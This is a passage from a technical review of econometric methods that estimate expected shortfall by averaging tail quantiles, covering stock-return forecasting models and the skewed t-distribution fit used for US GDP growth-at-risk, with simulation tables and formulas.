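| Spread | $x$ | Observations | Local average | Averaged quantiles | Separate logits | Ordered logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 250 | 0.209 | 0.162 | 0.176 | 0.192 |
| Constant | 0 | 1,000 | 0.110 | 0.078 | 0.105 | 0.170 |
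| Constant | −1.28 | 250 | 0.363 | 0.256 | 0.277 | 0.278 |
| Constant | −1.28 | 1,000 | 0.179 | 0.128 | 0.145 | 0.166 |
| Changing | 0 | 250 | 0.198 | 0.168 | 0.176 | 0.161 |
| Changing | 0 | 1,000 | 0.110 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.091 |
| Changing | −1.28 | 250 | 0.220 | 0.183 | 0.198 | 0.175 |
| Changing | −1.28 | 1,000 | 0.118 | 0.087 | 0.150 | 0.089 |

Averaged quantiles have the smallest error in six of the eight rows. The logit methods improve more slowly as the sample grows because some of their bias increases. In the last design, the separate logits are too severe by 0.053 with 250 observations and by 0.106 with 1,000, probably because a logistic curve has the wrong shape for normal data, which extra observations cannot fix.

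Both designs are favorable to averaged quantiles, though. The true quantiles are linear in $X$ (apart from extremely rare values of $X$ below −4 in the second design), the shocks have thin tails, and there is only one predictor.

The 1% shortfall is much harder to estimate. With 250 observations, Peracchi and Tanase fit a single quantile, at the 0.5% level, and the error at $x = 0$ with constant spread is 0.322, twice the error for the 5% shortfall. The logit methods failed 20 to 25 times for every 100 successes, because the fitted 1% quantile lay below every observation. The paper discards the failures and draws new samples, which probably makes the logit methods look better than they are.

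Peracchi and Tanase also forecast the 5% shortfall of daily S&P 500 excess returns between 1997 and 2004, using windows of 499 days and five predictors, including oil prices and the dividend yield. On days when the return fell below its forecast 5% quantile, it was on average 0.033 percentage points worse than the shortfall from averaged quantiles. A benchmark with no predictors missed by 0.052 points. They conclude that the methods with predictors tend to do better, but the evidence is weak. The average for the averaged quantiles comes from only 89 days, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.718, so its standard error is about 0.08, which is larger than the gap between the two methods.

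### How noisy is an average of regression quantiles?

The 2008 paper does not prove large-sample results for the averaged quantiles. It says the number of levels should grow with the sample for the estimate to converge to the true shortfall, and conjectures that the estimate is approximately normal because each regression quantile is. In simulations, the estimates look normal for the 5% and 10% shortfalls with 500 or more observations.

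Leorato, Peracchi and Tanase (2012), in *Asymptotically efficient estimation of the conditional expected shortfall*, provide the theory. Tanase's dissertation, which draws on an earlier version of that paper, proves that the estimate is asymptotically normal for a fixed grid. If the linear model is right, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{T}\,x'\Big[\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_i w_j\big(\min(\tau_i,\tau_j) - \tau_i\tau_j\big)\,J(\tau_i)^{-1} D\, J(\tau_j)^{-1}\Big]x,$$

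where $D$ is the average of $XX'$ and $J(\tau)$ is the same average weighted by the density of the outcome at its $\tau$-quantile. Far out in the tail the density is small, so $J^{-1}$ is large and the fit is noisy. The normal distribution in the theorem is centred on the grid's average of the true quantiles, and not on the true shortfall. A confidence interval built from the formula therefore ignores the grid error.

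The formula becomes much simpler if the predictor only shifts the distribution, without changing its shape. For one predictor with mean 0 and variance 1, and a very fine grid, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{1+x^2}\;\frac{s}{\sqrt{T}}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{\pi}\,\text{sd}\big(\max(Q(\pi) - \varepsilon,\,0)\big),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the shock and $Q(\pi)$ its quantile. For normal shocks and a 5% tail, $s$ is 2.47. With 250 observations, this predicts standard errors of 0.156 at $x = 0$ and 0.254 at $x = -1.28$. In the constant-spread simulations, the standard deviations are 0.160 and 0.255.

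Because of the factor $\sqrt{1+x^2}$, the noise at a predictor value three standard deviations from its mean is 3.2 times as large as at the mean. This matters for risk monitoring because forecasters care most about the shortfall in such conditions, for example during a financial crisis.

### A finer grid or less noise

For t-distributed shocks with three degrees of freedom, $s$ is 13.0, more than five times its value for normal shocks. The table compares grids using the large-sample formula, for a 5% shortfall of −3.874 at the average value of the predictor. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared grid error and the squared noise.

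**Errors with t-distributed shocks, midpoint levels and equal weights (own calculations)**

| Number of levels | Grid error | Noise, 250 obs. | Total, 250 obs. | Noise, 2,500 obs. | Total, 2,500 obs. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Very many | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

With 250 observations, four levels are more accurate than a very fine grid, because leaving out the extreme quantiles removes more noise than it adds in bias. With 2,500 observations, the fine grid is more accurate. For normal shocks, however, extra levels reduce the grid error without adding noise. With 250 observations, the noise is 0.17 for one level and 0.16 for four or more.

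Chetverikov, Liu and Tsyvinski (2022), in *Weighted-average quantile regression*, give a stronger warning about a related method by Chun, Shapiro and Uryasev (2011), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk and Average Value-at-Risk*, which also replaces the integral with a sum over a grid. They write that its variance generally blows up as the grid gets finer. For the equally weighted average in the simple setting above, the noise has a finite limit if the tail index is above 2, because $s$ is then finite, and grows without bound otherwise. A t-distribution with two degrees of freedom falls in the second case. In Peracchi and Tanase's simulations from this distribution without predictors, doubling the sample did not reduce the standard deviation of the estimated 5% shortfall, which was 2.13 with 250 observations and 2.15 with 500. The true shortfall is −6.12.

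Leorato and colleagues try to reduce the noise by giving the levels unequal weights. In the four-level grid above, the terms involving the lowest level make up 73% of the variance. Giving that level less weight can reduce the noise, but it makes the shortfall too mild unless other weights compensate. The weights must therefore satisfy $\sum w_i Q(\tau_i \mid x) = SF(\pi \mid x)$, which requires knowing the shortfall in advance. In practice, the method keeps the reweighted estimate close to the equally weighted one.

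The best weights bring modest gains. Tanase's dissertation calculates that, with 25 levels in a 10% tail, they lower the variance by 1.4% for normal shocks, 6.6% for a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and 17.5% with two. A 6.6% reduction has about the same effect as 7% more data. In simulations that take the true distribution as known when choosing weights, the variance falls by 2% to 13% for a heavy-tailed distribution with tail index 3.3, but rises by up to 6% for normal shocks with changing spread. For six European stock indices, the estimated weights were so close to equal that the forecasts hardly changed.

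### Does every quantile have to be linear?

Averaging coefficients assumes that the quantile at every level in the tail is linear in the predictors. Chetverikov and colleagues object that this is a much stronger assumption than a linear shortfall requires, and that it makes the forecaster fit extreme quantiles, which are hard to estimate. In their study of US industry portfolios, averaging coefficients and fitting the shortfall directly give significantly different estimates of how shortfall depends on common market factors, which they attribute to quantiles that are not linear in those factors. Li, Zhang and He (2026) make a similar point about extra assumptions in *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization*, and both papers propose regressions that fit the shortfall directly.

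Linearity also cannot hold exactly at every quantile level if the slopes differ and the predictors are unbounded, since the lines must cross somewhere. In the changing-spread simulations, all the quantile lines meet at $x = -4$. The predictor almost never reaches that value, so the linear model does well. A financial conditions index that jumps several standard deviations in a crisis could come much closer to such a crossing point.

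### Which levels a few hundred observations can reach

A fitted quantile line at level $\tau$ has at most $\tau T$ observations strictly below it. If there were more, lowering the line slightly would reduce the total check loss. At any level below $1/T$, no observation can therefore lie below the line, and the total check loss is $\tau$ times the summed distances from the line up to the observations. The factor $\tau$ doesn't affect which line minimizes this loss, so every level below $1/T$ gives the same line. Including more than one such level in a grid adds no information.

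Peracchi and Tanase stay just above this limit. They use 5, 10 and 20 levels in the 5% tail for 250, 500 and 1,000 observations, so the lowest levels are 0.5%, 0.25% and 0.125%. In each case, an expected 1.25 observations fall below the lowest line. They chose the number of levels after some experimentation and leave an automatic rule to future research.

A quantile may be too noisy to use alone even if the software can fit it. With 250 observations and t-distributed shocks with three degrees of freedom, the formula gives a standard error of 0.30 for the 5% quantile, 0.51 for the 2.5% quantile and 1.06 for the 1% quantile, whose true value is −4.54. About 12, 6 and 2 observations lie below the three lines. For a sample of this size, 2.5% is a reasonable minimum level for quantiles that are interpreted individually. Lower quantiles can still contribute to an average, as they do in the simulations,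 but they add a lot of noise when the tails are heavy.

Quarterly GDP samples are smaller still. With the 170 or so observations in *Vulnerable Growth*, every quantile level below 0.6% gives the same fit. Observations of four-quarter growth also overlap, so the sample contains less information than the same number of independent observations would.

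## Averaging quantile forecasts of daily stock returns

Forecasters have thousands of daily stock returns to work with, but volatility changes from week to week, and the tail quantiles change with it. Liu and Luger, like Storti and Wang, forecast these changing quantiles and average those below the value-at-risk level. Liu and Luger fit quantiles nearer the centre of the distribution, where observations are plentiful, and use them to rescale a fixed tail shape. Storti and Wang fit several tail quantiles directly, none below 0.5%, and estimate weights that compensate for the missing part of the tail.

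### One scale for every quantile

Let $y_t$ be the return on day $t$ minus its median, which Liu and Luger either set to zero or forecast from the previous day's return. Choose a level $p$ below one half. The scale is the gap between two symmetric quantiles of $y_t$, given the past:

$$s_t = Q_t(1-p) - Q_t(p).$$

With $p = 25\%$ this is the interquartile range. It does the job that the standard deviation does in a GARCH model, the usual model of changing volatility in finance. A single extreme return can distort a standard deviation much more than a gap between quantiles. The scale follows the recursion

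$$s_t = \omega + \beta s_{t-1} + \gamma\,|y_{t-1}|,$$

so a large move yesterday, in either direction, widens today's distribution, and the effect fades over the following days.

To estimate the recursion, Liu and Luger give each of the two quantiles an equation of its own, for $k = p$ and $k = 1-p$:

$$Q_t(k) = \omega(k) + \Big(\beta + \gamma\,\frac{|y_{t-1}|}{s_{t-1}}\Big)\,Q_{t-1}(k).$$

The two equations share $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and differ only in their intercepts. Subtracting one from the other gives back the recursion for the scale, with $\omega = \omega(1-p) - \omega(p)$. The parameters minimise the sum of the check losses at the two levels, with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ at least zero and $\omega(p)$ below $\omega(1-p)$. These restrictions stop the two quantiles from crossing. A second version has one $\gamma$ for days after a rise and another for days after a fall. It allows for the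 leverage effect, the tendency of falling prices to raise volatility more than rising prices do.

Dividing each past return by its scale gives rescaled returns $z_t = y_t/s_t$. If the model is right, their distribution doesn't change over time, so the whole window can serve as one sample. The forecaster takes the $\tau$-quantile of that sample and multiplies it by tomorrow's scale:

$$\hat Q_{T+1}(\tau) = \hat\mu_{T+1} + \hat s_{T+1}\,\hat Q_z(\tau).$$

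As an example with invented parameters and returns in percent, let $p = 25\%$, $\omega = 0.03$, $\beta = 0.9$, $\gamma = 0.12$, and yesterday's scale be 1.4. If the market fell 3% yesterday, today's scale is $0.03 + 0.9 \times 1.4 + 0.12 \times 3 = 1.65$. If it did not move, the scale is 1.29. If the rescaled returns are normal, their quantiles at 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5% are −1.66, −1.45, −1.32 and −1.22, which average −1.41. Multiplying this average by today's scale gives an estimated 5% shortfall of −2.33% after the fall and −1.82% after no move.

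All the tail quantiles move in proportion to one number, so when the median is zero, the ratio of the shortfall to the value-at-risk changes only slowly, as old returns leave the window and new ones enter. The model would therefore miss a crisis that made extreme losses more common relative to ordinary bad days. But the forecaster never has to fit a dynamic equation at the 0.1% level, where a five-year window contains one or two observations.

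The shortfall estimate is the average of $\hat Q_{T+1}$ at the right endpoints of $N$ equal intervals between 0 and the tail level. Liu and Luger compute it for five scales, with $p$ equal to 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25%, and average the results, because no single $p$ is best for every distribution. Averaging across scales helps most in small samples. In one set of simulations with 250 heavy-tailed returns, the mean absolute error of the 2.5% shortfall was 0.317 with averaging and 0.331 with the best single $p$. With 2,500 returns, the errors were 0.124 and 0.125.

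For a given $N$, averaging over levels first or over $p$ first gives the same result, because both steps are plain averages and adding up a table by rows or by columns gives the same total. Liu and Luger write that the order matters and that the forecaster should average over levels first.

### When to stop adding levels

The method chooses $N$ by starting with four levels and adding one at a time until the estimate changes by less than 0.0001. For the standard normal and a 5% tail, it stops at $N = 98$ with the error of about 0.011 noted earlier, because each extra level removes only about $1/N$ of the remaining error (own calculation). The error is larger for heavier tails. For a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and unit variance, the method uses about 240 levels and still leaves an error of 0.038, or 1.7% of the shortfall.

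The stopping point also depends on the units, because the tolerance is an absolute number. The figures above apply to returns in percent with a standard deviation near 1. If the same returns were in decimals (0.01 for 1%), the rule would stop at nine levels and underestimate the magnitude of the shortfall by 4%.

The grid is not really necessary here, because the low quantiles come from a sample of rescaled returns, whose quantile function is a step function with one step per observation. With 1,250 returns, the worst 5% consists of 62 steps and half of another. As $N$ grows, the average over levels approaches the mean of those worst returns, which the forecaster could compute directly. Filtered historical simulation, an older method, does this with returns divided by a GARCH standard deviation. Because the steps in real samples are uneven, two successive averages can also agree by chance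 long before $N = 98$, a problem the direct calculation would avoid.

In practice the grid error is small compared with the noise. In the simulations below, the mean absolute error of the method's 5% shortfall is at least 0.085. But unlike the noise, the grid error doesn't average out over many days, because it always makes the shortfall too mild.

### Simulated returns with a known shortfall

Liu and Luger simulate 1,000 series of 1,250 daily returns, about five years each, and forecast the next day's shortfall. Volatility follows a recursion that none of the competing models matches exactly. The shocks are t-distributed with either 20 degrees of freedom (thin tails) or 5 (heavy tails). They are either symmetric or skewed towards losses. Half of the designs include a leverage effect.

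The table shows the mean absolute error of the 2.5% shortfall. "Scale" is Liu and Luger's method with the same response to rises and falls, and "scale, asymmetric" has separate responses. EGARCH is a GARCH-type model that allows for leverage, here with normal shocks.

| Leverage | Shocks | Scale | Scale, asymmetric | GARCH, t shocks | GARCH, skewed t shocks | EGARCH, normal shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
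| No | Thin, symmetric | 0.106 | 0.117 | 0.075 | 0.083 | 0.100 |
| No | Thin, skewed | 0.134 | 0.142 | 0.394 | 0.106 | 0.504 |
| No | Heavy, symmetric | 0.164 | 0.171 | 0.118 | 0.126 | 0.327 |
| No | Heavy, skewed | 0.222 | 0.228 | 0.656 | 0.179 | 0.904 |
| Yes | Thin, symmetric | 0.208 | 0.125 | 0.205 | 0.210 | 0.113 |
| Yes | Thin, skewed | 0.268 | 0.174 | 0.441 | 0.218 | 0.586 |
| Yes | Heavy, symmetric | 0.248 | 0.186 | 0.239 | 0.245 | 0.349 |
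| Yes | Heavy, skewed | 0.342 | 0.279 | 0.743 | 0.272 | 1.055 |

For scale, the true shortfall in the third row is typically about −2.2 (own calculation), so an error of 0.164 is about 7%.

Without leverage, a GARCH model that assumes the correct family of shock distributions is the most accurate, as expected, because it has much less to estimate. The symmetric scale method's error is 28 to 41% larger. But when the shocks are skewed, GARCH with symmetric t shocks has about three times the error of the scale method. Someone who doesn't know the distribution might therefore reasonably choose the scale method, even though it is moderately less accurate than a correctly specified GARCH model.

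When returns have a leverage effect, the asymmetric scale method has the smallest error in two of the four designs and comes close in the other two. EGARCH is better when the shocks are thin-tailed and symmetric, and a GARCH model with skewed t shocks is slightly better when they are heavy-tailed and skewed.

Liu and Luger also include GJR-GARCH, which adds a separate response to negative returns to capture leverage. With t shocks, its mean absolute errors for the shortfall are identical, to three decimals, to those of the GARCH model without that response, in every leverage design and at every tail level. The extra term seems to have had almost no effect in the fitted models. If it had had more effect, GJR-GARCH might have matched the scale method, so the simulations probably overstate the method's advantage over parametric models.

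### Eight stock indices, 2002 to 2024

The test on real data uses 5,356 daily returns for each of eight indices: the S&P 500, Dow Jones, NASDAQ, EURO STOXX 50, FTSE 100, DAX, CAC 40 and Canada's TSX. Liu and Luger refit 28 models every day on the previous 1,250 returns, which leaves 4,106 one-day forecasts per index. They score the value-at-risk and shortfall forecasts jointly, using a single loss function.

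The asymmetric scale method does best overall. At the 5% tail level, its average rank across the eight indices is 1.8, compared with 4.1 for the next-best model. At 2.5%, its average rank is 3.2, and it comes first on four indices but twelfth on the EURO STOXX 50. At 1%, its average rank of 4.5 is nearly the same as the 4.4 of a GJR-GARCH model with skewed t shocks.

Ranks can exaggerate small differences, so Liu and Luger also run a test that drops the weaker models until it can no longer distinguish those that remain. At the 1% level, 18 of the 28 models remain on all eight indices, so the data hardly separate them. At the 2.5% level, only five remain on all eight. Two are versions of the scale method, and the other three fit value-at-risk and shortfall jointly. The indices tend to fall on the same days, so they provide fewer than eight independent tests.

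The symmetric scale method averages quantiles in the same way as the asymmetric one but ranks only 17th at 2.5% and 22nd at 5%. The averaging therefore cannot explain the asymmetric method's good results, which depend on letting falls and rises affect volatility differently.

### Weights that make up for the missing tail

Storti and Wang fit a separate equation for each level. They use CAViaR (conditional autoregressive value-at-risk), a model that Engle and Manganelli published in 2004, in which a quantile depends on its own previous value and on the size of the last return:

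$$Q_t(\tau) = \beta_0(\tau) + \beta_1(\tau)\,|r_{t-1}| + \beta_2(\tau)\,Q_{t-1}(\tau).$$

A second version has different coefficients after rises and falls. The quantile levels run from 0.5% to 2.5%, and Storti and Wang rearrange any quantiles that cross. Unlike the scale method, using a separate equation for each level allows the extreme quantiles to react to news differently from the less extreme ones. But each equation's parameters must be estimated separately, and only nine or ten returns in a sample of 1,900 days fall below the 0.5% quantile, so the grid goes no lower.

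The shortfall forecast is a constant plus a weighted sum of the fitted quantiles:

$$\widehat{SF}_t = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,Q_t(\tau_i).$$

The constant $w_0$ shifts the forecast by the same amount every day, while the sum of the weights, which need not equal 1, scales it with the day's quantiles. The difference matters when volatility changes a lot. In Storti and Wang's simulations with ten quantile levels, the plain average understates the size of the shortfall by 0.137 on average, against a mean shortfall of −1.743. A constant of −0.137 corrects this on an average day. If volatility triples, the error grows to 0.411 and the constant corrects only a third of it. Weights that sum to about 1.09 would correct the forecast on both days (own calculation).

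Estimated weights can also play down the noisiest extreme quantiles, which was the aim of Leorato and colleagues' unequal weights. With ten levels, however, free weights mean ten more parameters to learn from the few dozen returns in the tail. Storti and Wang therefore take the weights from the Beta density, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters:

$$w_i = \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(a)\,\Gamma(b)}\,x_i^{a-1}(1-x_i)^{b-1}.$$

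Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, and the points $x_i$ are evenly spaced, with the lowest level nearest 0. Depending on $a$ and $b$, the curve can fall, rise, or have a hump in the middle. The formula gives a weight of zero at $x = 1$ when $b$ is above 1, so Storti and Wang add a dummy level just above 2.5% to receive that zero weight and keep the 2.5% quantile in the average.

Estimation takes two steps. The first fits each quantile equation by minimising its own check loss. The second holds those quantiles fixed and chooses $w_0$, $a$ and $b$ to minimise the joint loss for value-at-risk and shortfall. *Modelling uncertainty in financial tail risk* (2021), which builds on the same framework, notes that a forecaster using only a few levels can easily estimate each weight freely instead.

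The Beta formula is less flexible than it looks. A density on the interval from 0 to 1 averages 1, so ten weights taken from a smooth hump would add up to about ten. To estimate the shortfall, the weights must add up to roughly one, because each quantile is about as large as the shortfall. The fit can meet this requirement only by putting most of the area under the curve in the narrow gaps beyond the first and last grid points, which makes the weights largest at one or both ends of the grid.

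In the simulations, the fitted weights peak at the lowest level and just below the highest. Storti and Wang interpret the lower peak as compensation for the outcomes below 0.5%. That may be part of the reason, but the formula tends to produce peaks at the ends anyway. Dividing the weights by their sum, and estimating the sum as a separate parameter, would remove this constraint.

### Equal weights against fitted weights

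Storti and Wang compare five ways of combining the same fitted quantiles, which shows how much each correction helps. The table shows their results using ten quantile levels between 0.5% and 2.5%.

The two simulation columns give the difference between the average forecast and the average true shortfall over 1,000 series. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so these figures measure bias, not the size of a typical error. The quantile equation has the right form for the simulated data only in the "matching" column. The true shortfalls are −1.743 and −2.414.

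The other two columns use seven stock indices and the asymmetric quantile equations. They show the joint loss summed over 400 or 2,000 days from January 2008 and averaged across the indices. A lower loss is better.

| Combination | Bias, matching | Bias, non-matching | Loss, 400 days | Loss, 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.137 | 0.201 | 1,097.1 | 4,311.4 |
| Plain average plus constant | 0.016 | 0.029 | 1,089.7 | 4,296.2 |
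| Equal weights, free sum, constant | 0.009 | 0.025 | 1,089.3 | 4,296.4 |
| Beta weights, constant | 0.005 | 0.020 | 1,089.3 | 4,296.5 |
| Free weights, constant | 0.007 | 0.022 | 1,088.9 | 4,295.7 |

As in the simulations, the constant accounts for almost all of the improvement on real data. It lowers the 2,000-day loss by 15 points, and the losses of the four corrected versions are then within one point of each other. In the simulations, letting the sum of the weights vary reduces the bias further, and the shape of the weights gives a small additional reduction, but neither has a visible effect on real returns. With asymmetric quantile equations, the test for separating models keeps the corrected versions on all seven indices in almost every comparison but excludes the plain average on up to three.

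The choice of quantile equation matters more than any of this. With Beta weights and ten levels, the 2,000-day loss is 4,364.9 for the symmetric equation and 4,296.5 for the asymmetric one, a difference of 68 points. This agrees with the results for Liu and Luger's two versions.

The number of levels hardly matters once the forecaster applies a correction. Beta weights with three levels have the best average rank of all 40 models over the 400 days that include the worst of the financial crisis. Over 2,000 days, three equally weighted quantiles plus a constant tie for the best average rank, 5.9, with a model that multiplies the value-at-risk by an estimated factor. This multiplier model also has the lowest average loss in both periods and needs no quantiles below 2.5%. The comparison therefore gives little support to the idea that several tail quantiles contain useful information about the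 shortfall that a single one lacks.

How weighted quantiles compare with ordinary volatility models depends on the period. Over 2,000 days, the weighted quantiles with asymmetric equations have lower losses than GJR-GARCH with t shocks (4,295.2 with Beta weights and three levels, against 4,339.9). Over the 400 crisis days, both have an average loss of 1,087.4.

### Forecasts for ten days ahead

Both methods forecast one day ahead, while international capital rules for banks focus on ten-day risk. A quantile equation such as CAViaR cannot directly forecast ten days ahead, because each day's quantile depends on the previous day's return, which is unknown beyond the first forecast day. Gerlach, Naimoli and Storti (2025) simulate the missing returns in *Using quantile time series and historical simulation to forecast financial risk*.

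They fit a quantile equation at one level and divide each past return by the size of its fitted quantile. To simulate a path, they draw one of these rescaled returns at random and multiply it by tomorrow's quantile forecast to get a possible return for tomorrow. They feed that return into the equation to get the next day's quantile, repeat this for ten days, and add up the returns. In the simulation study, they generate 25,000 such paths and estimate the 2.5% shortfall as the mean of the worst 2.5% of the totals. They don't need to average over quantile levels, because the simulated paths supply the whole distribution. As in Liu and Luger's model, one number that changes over time rescales a fixed distribution of shocks.

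The level at which the forecaster fits the equation need not be the level of the risk forecast. Gerlach and colleagues find that levels between 5% and 15% usually work best for forecasts at 1% and 2.5%. A calculation for a fixed distribution shows why. The sampling error of a fitted $\tau$-quantile, relative to the size of the quantile, is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)}}{f(Q(\tau))\,|Q(\tau)|}.$$

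Far out in the tail the density $f$ is tiny, so the quantile estimate is noisy. Near the median the quantile is close to zero and carries little information about how spread out the returns are. The noise relative to the quantile's size is smallest at about 5.8% for the normal distribution and 9.7% for a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom (own calculations). Gerlach and colleagues get almost the same levels, 5.75% and 9.75%, from the standard errors of the full dynamic model. Fitting at 1% instead raises the relative noise by 25% for the normal distribution and by 71% for the t. These results also support Liu and Luger's choice of scales with $p$ between 5 and 25%, although the upper end is probably too close to the centre.

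In simulations of 3,000 returns with those t-distributed shocks, fitting the equation at 1% ranks last of seven methods for one-day forecasts. Fitting at 15% ranks second, just behind filtered historical simulation with a GARCH model. The GARCH method is the most accurate with normal shocks but falls well behind when the tails are much heavier, with 2.5 degrees of freedom or fewer.

On real data, one-day forecasts from the quantile method for Microsoft, Gen Digital and Agilent survive a test against 27 rivals in 6 to 9 of 12 comparisons, while those from the GARCH version survive in 4. The quantile method has no clear advantage for the S&P 500, FTSE 100 and ASX 200 indices. A likely reason for the difference is that single stocks have heavier tails, since one company's bad news can move its price by 10% or more in a day.

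The ten-day forecasts for the three stocks improve clearly only when the quantile equation also uses each day's high-low price range. The best versions of this model, with estimation levels from 5 to 15%, survive 11 or 12 of the 12 comparisons. For the three indices, almost every model survives most of the comparisons. The ten-day test has only about 370 separate periods, so roughly nine fall in the worst 2.5% and fewer than four in the worst 1%.

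## Four quantiles and a skewed t-distribution: US GDP growth in Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone

Quarterly GDP growth provides far fewer observations than daily stock returns, so in *Vulnerable Growth* Adrian and colleagues fit no quantiles below the 5% level. They fit quantiles at 5, 25, 75 and 95%, and use a skewed t-distribution to fill the gaps between them and to supply both tails.

### The quantile regressions

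The outcome is the annualised average growth rate of real GDP over the next quarter or the next four quarters. The predictors are growth in the current quarter and the NFCI, the Chicago Fed's National Financial Conditions Index. The index combines 105 measures of activity in money, debt and equity markets and in the banking system, and positive values mean tighter conditions than average. It starts in January 1973, which is why the study's sample does too. For each level $\tau$ and horizon $h$, the fitted quantile is

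$$Q_{t+h}(\tau) = a_\tau + b_\tau\,\text{growth}_t + c_\tau\,\text{NFCI}_t.$$

The slope on the NFCI varies widely across quantiles. To check whether chance could explain this, Adrian and colleagues simulate 1,000 samples from a linear model with normal shocks, in which the slope is the same at every quantile. At both low and high quantiles, the estimated NFCI slopes differ from the ordinary regression slope at the 10% significance level. The slopes on current growth do not differ significantly across quantiles, so current growth helps to predict the centre of the distribution but provides little information about its tails.

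When financial conditions tighten, the median forecast falls and the gap between the 25% and 75% quantiles widens. Both changes push the 5% quantile down. They roughly cancel at the 95% quantile, so it hardly moves.

The NFCI changes slowly from quarter to quarter, which can bias a regression that uses it as a predictor. *Reassessing growth vulnerability (replication data)* describes a replication with estimators designed for such predictors, and the original results still hold.

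### Fitting the skewed t-distribution

Write $z = (y-\mu)/\sigma$ for growth after subtracting a location $\mu$ and dividing by a scale $\sigma$. The skewed t-distribution that Adrian and colleagues take from Azzalini and Capitanio has the density

$$f(y) = \frac{2}{\sigma}\; t_\nu(z)\; T_{\nu+1}\!\left(\alpha z\sqrt{\frac{\nu+1}{\nu+z^2}}\right),$$

where $t_\nu$ is the density of an ordinary t-distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom and $T_{\nu+1}$ is the cumulative probability of one with $\nu+1$. The formula takes a t-distribution and multiplies it at each point by a factor between 0 and 2. If the shape parameter $\alpha$ is negative, the factor is above 1 on the left and below 1 on the right, which moves probability towards low growth. If $\alpha$ is zero, the factor is 1 everywhere and the curve is symmetric.

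The location $\mu$ differs from the mean and the median unless $\alpha$ is zero. In the study's forecast from the fourth quarter of 2008, $\mu$ is 2.1%, and 73% of the distribution lies below it.

For each quarter, Adrian and colleagues choose the four parameters that minimise the squared distance between the regression quantiles and the quantiles of the curve:

$$\min_{\mu,\sigma,\alpha,\nu}\;\sum_{\tau \in \{0.05,\,0.25,\,0.75,\,0.95\}} \big(\hat Q(\tau) - F^{-1}(\tau;\mu,\sigma,\alpha,\nu)\big)^2.$$

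Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone fit four parameters to four quantiles, but they restrict $\nu$ to whole numbers. Only the other three parameters can vary continuously, so the curve can pass close to the four quantiles but usually not exactly through them. Their description of the fit as exactly identified is therefore not quite true.

The parameter $\nu$ matters most for the shortfall. Far out in either tail, the skewing factor approaches a constant, so the density decays like an ordinary t-density. The tail index is therefore $\nu$ on both sides for any $\alpha$.

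The estimate of $\nu$ depends mostly on the distance between the 5% and 95% quantiles divided by the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles. For a t-distribution, this ratio is 3.58 with two degrees of freedom, 3.08 with three, 2.59 with ten and 2.49 with thirty, and 2.44 for the normal. Skewness changes the ratio only slightly. The estimate of how bad the worst 5% of outcomes could be therefore depends on a ratio that uses no quantile below 5% and is affected as much by the upper quantiles as by the lower ones.

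### Shortfall and longrise from the fitted curve

Adrian and colleagues compute the 5% shortfall and longrise from the quantile function of the fitted curve. For $\nu > 1$, integration by parts turns the shortfall into a formula that needs no numerical integral. Let $q$ be the $\pi$-quantile of $z$, $g$ the density of $z$ and $m$ its mean. Then

$$SF(\pi) = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\pi}\left[m\,T_{\nu+1}\!\left(q\sqrt{\frac{(1+\alpha^2)(\nu+1)}{\nu}}\right) - \frac{\nu+q^2}{\nu-1}\,g(q)\right].$$

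The shortfall falls without limit as $\nu$ approaches 1. At $\nu = 1$ it is minus infinity and the longrise is plus infinity, although all four fitted quantiles are finite. The study requires only that $\nu$ be a positive integer, which allows $\nu = 1$.

### Similar quantiles, different shortfalls

The blog post *Growth-at-Risk IMF Tool* (2020) lists the fitted parameters for three of the study's one-quarter-ahead forecasts, which match those in the released code. It also refits the same forecasts with $\nu$ fixed at 2, so comparing the two sets of fits shows how much $\nu$ matters in practice. The post uses 2 because the International Monetary Fund's growth-at-risk software fixes $\nu$ at that value in every quarter, to stop the curve from drifting towards a normal distribution.

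The table shows two of these quarters. The parameters come from the post, and the quantiles, shortfalls and longrises are original calculations from them.

| | 2008 Q4, free $\nu$ | 2008 Q4, $\nu$ fixed | 2006 Q2, free $\nu$ | 2006 Q2, $\nu$ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom $\nu$ | 3 | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| Location $\mu$ | 2.117 | 1.467 | 1.921 | 3.390 |
| Scale $\sigma$ | 2.614 | 1.975 | 2.707 | 1.188 |
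| Shape $\alpha$ | −0.860 | −0.521 | 1.802 | 0.325 |
| 5% quantile | −5.9 | −5.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 25% quantile | −1.2 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 75% quantile | 2.3 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| 95% quantile | 5.0 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| **5% shortfall** | **−10.6** | **−13.9** | **0.2** | **−2.3** |
| **5% longrise** | **7.3** | **9.4** | **8.6** | **12.1** |

In the 2008 forecast, the two curves differ by less than a quarter of a point at each of the four quantiles, but their expected shortfalls differ by 3.3 points. In the 2006 forecast, the curves differ by up to 0.4 points at the quantiles. There, one curve implies that the economy still grows slightly, on average, in the worst 5% of cases, and the other implies that it shrinks at a rate of 2.3%.

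The sample is too small to settle which curve is right. If growth were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, an estimate of its 5% quantile from the study's 170 or so quarters would have a standard error of about half a point, even without any predictors. That is larger than any gap between the curves' quantiles.

The choice of $\nu$ also affects comparisons over time. Adrian and colleagues describe $\alpha$ and $\nu$ as relatively stable, but in the post's three forecasts $\nu$ is 30 in 2006, 3 in 2008 and 30 in 2014. Because $\nu$ takes only integer values, a small change in the regression quantiles can make the estimated shortfall jump. Fixing $\nu$ removes these jumps but imposes the same tail index in calm and turbulent periods.

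### Cutting off the tail

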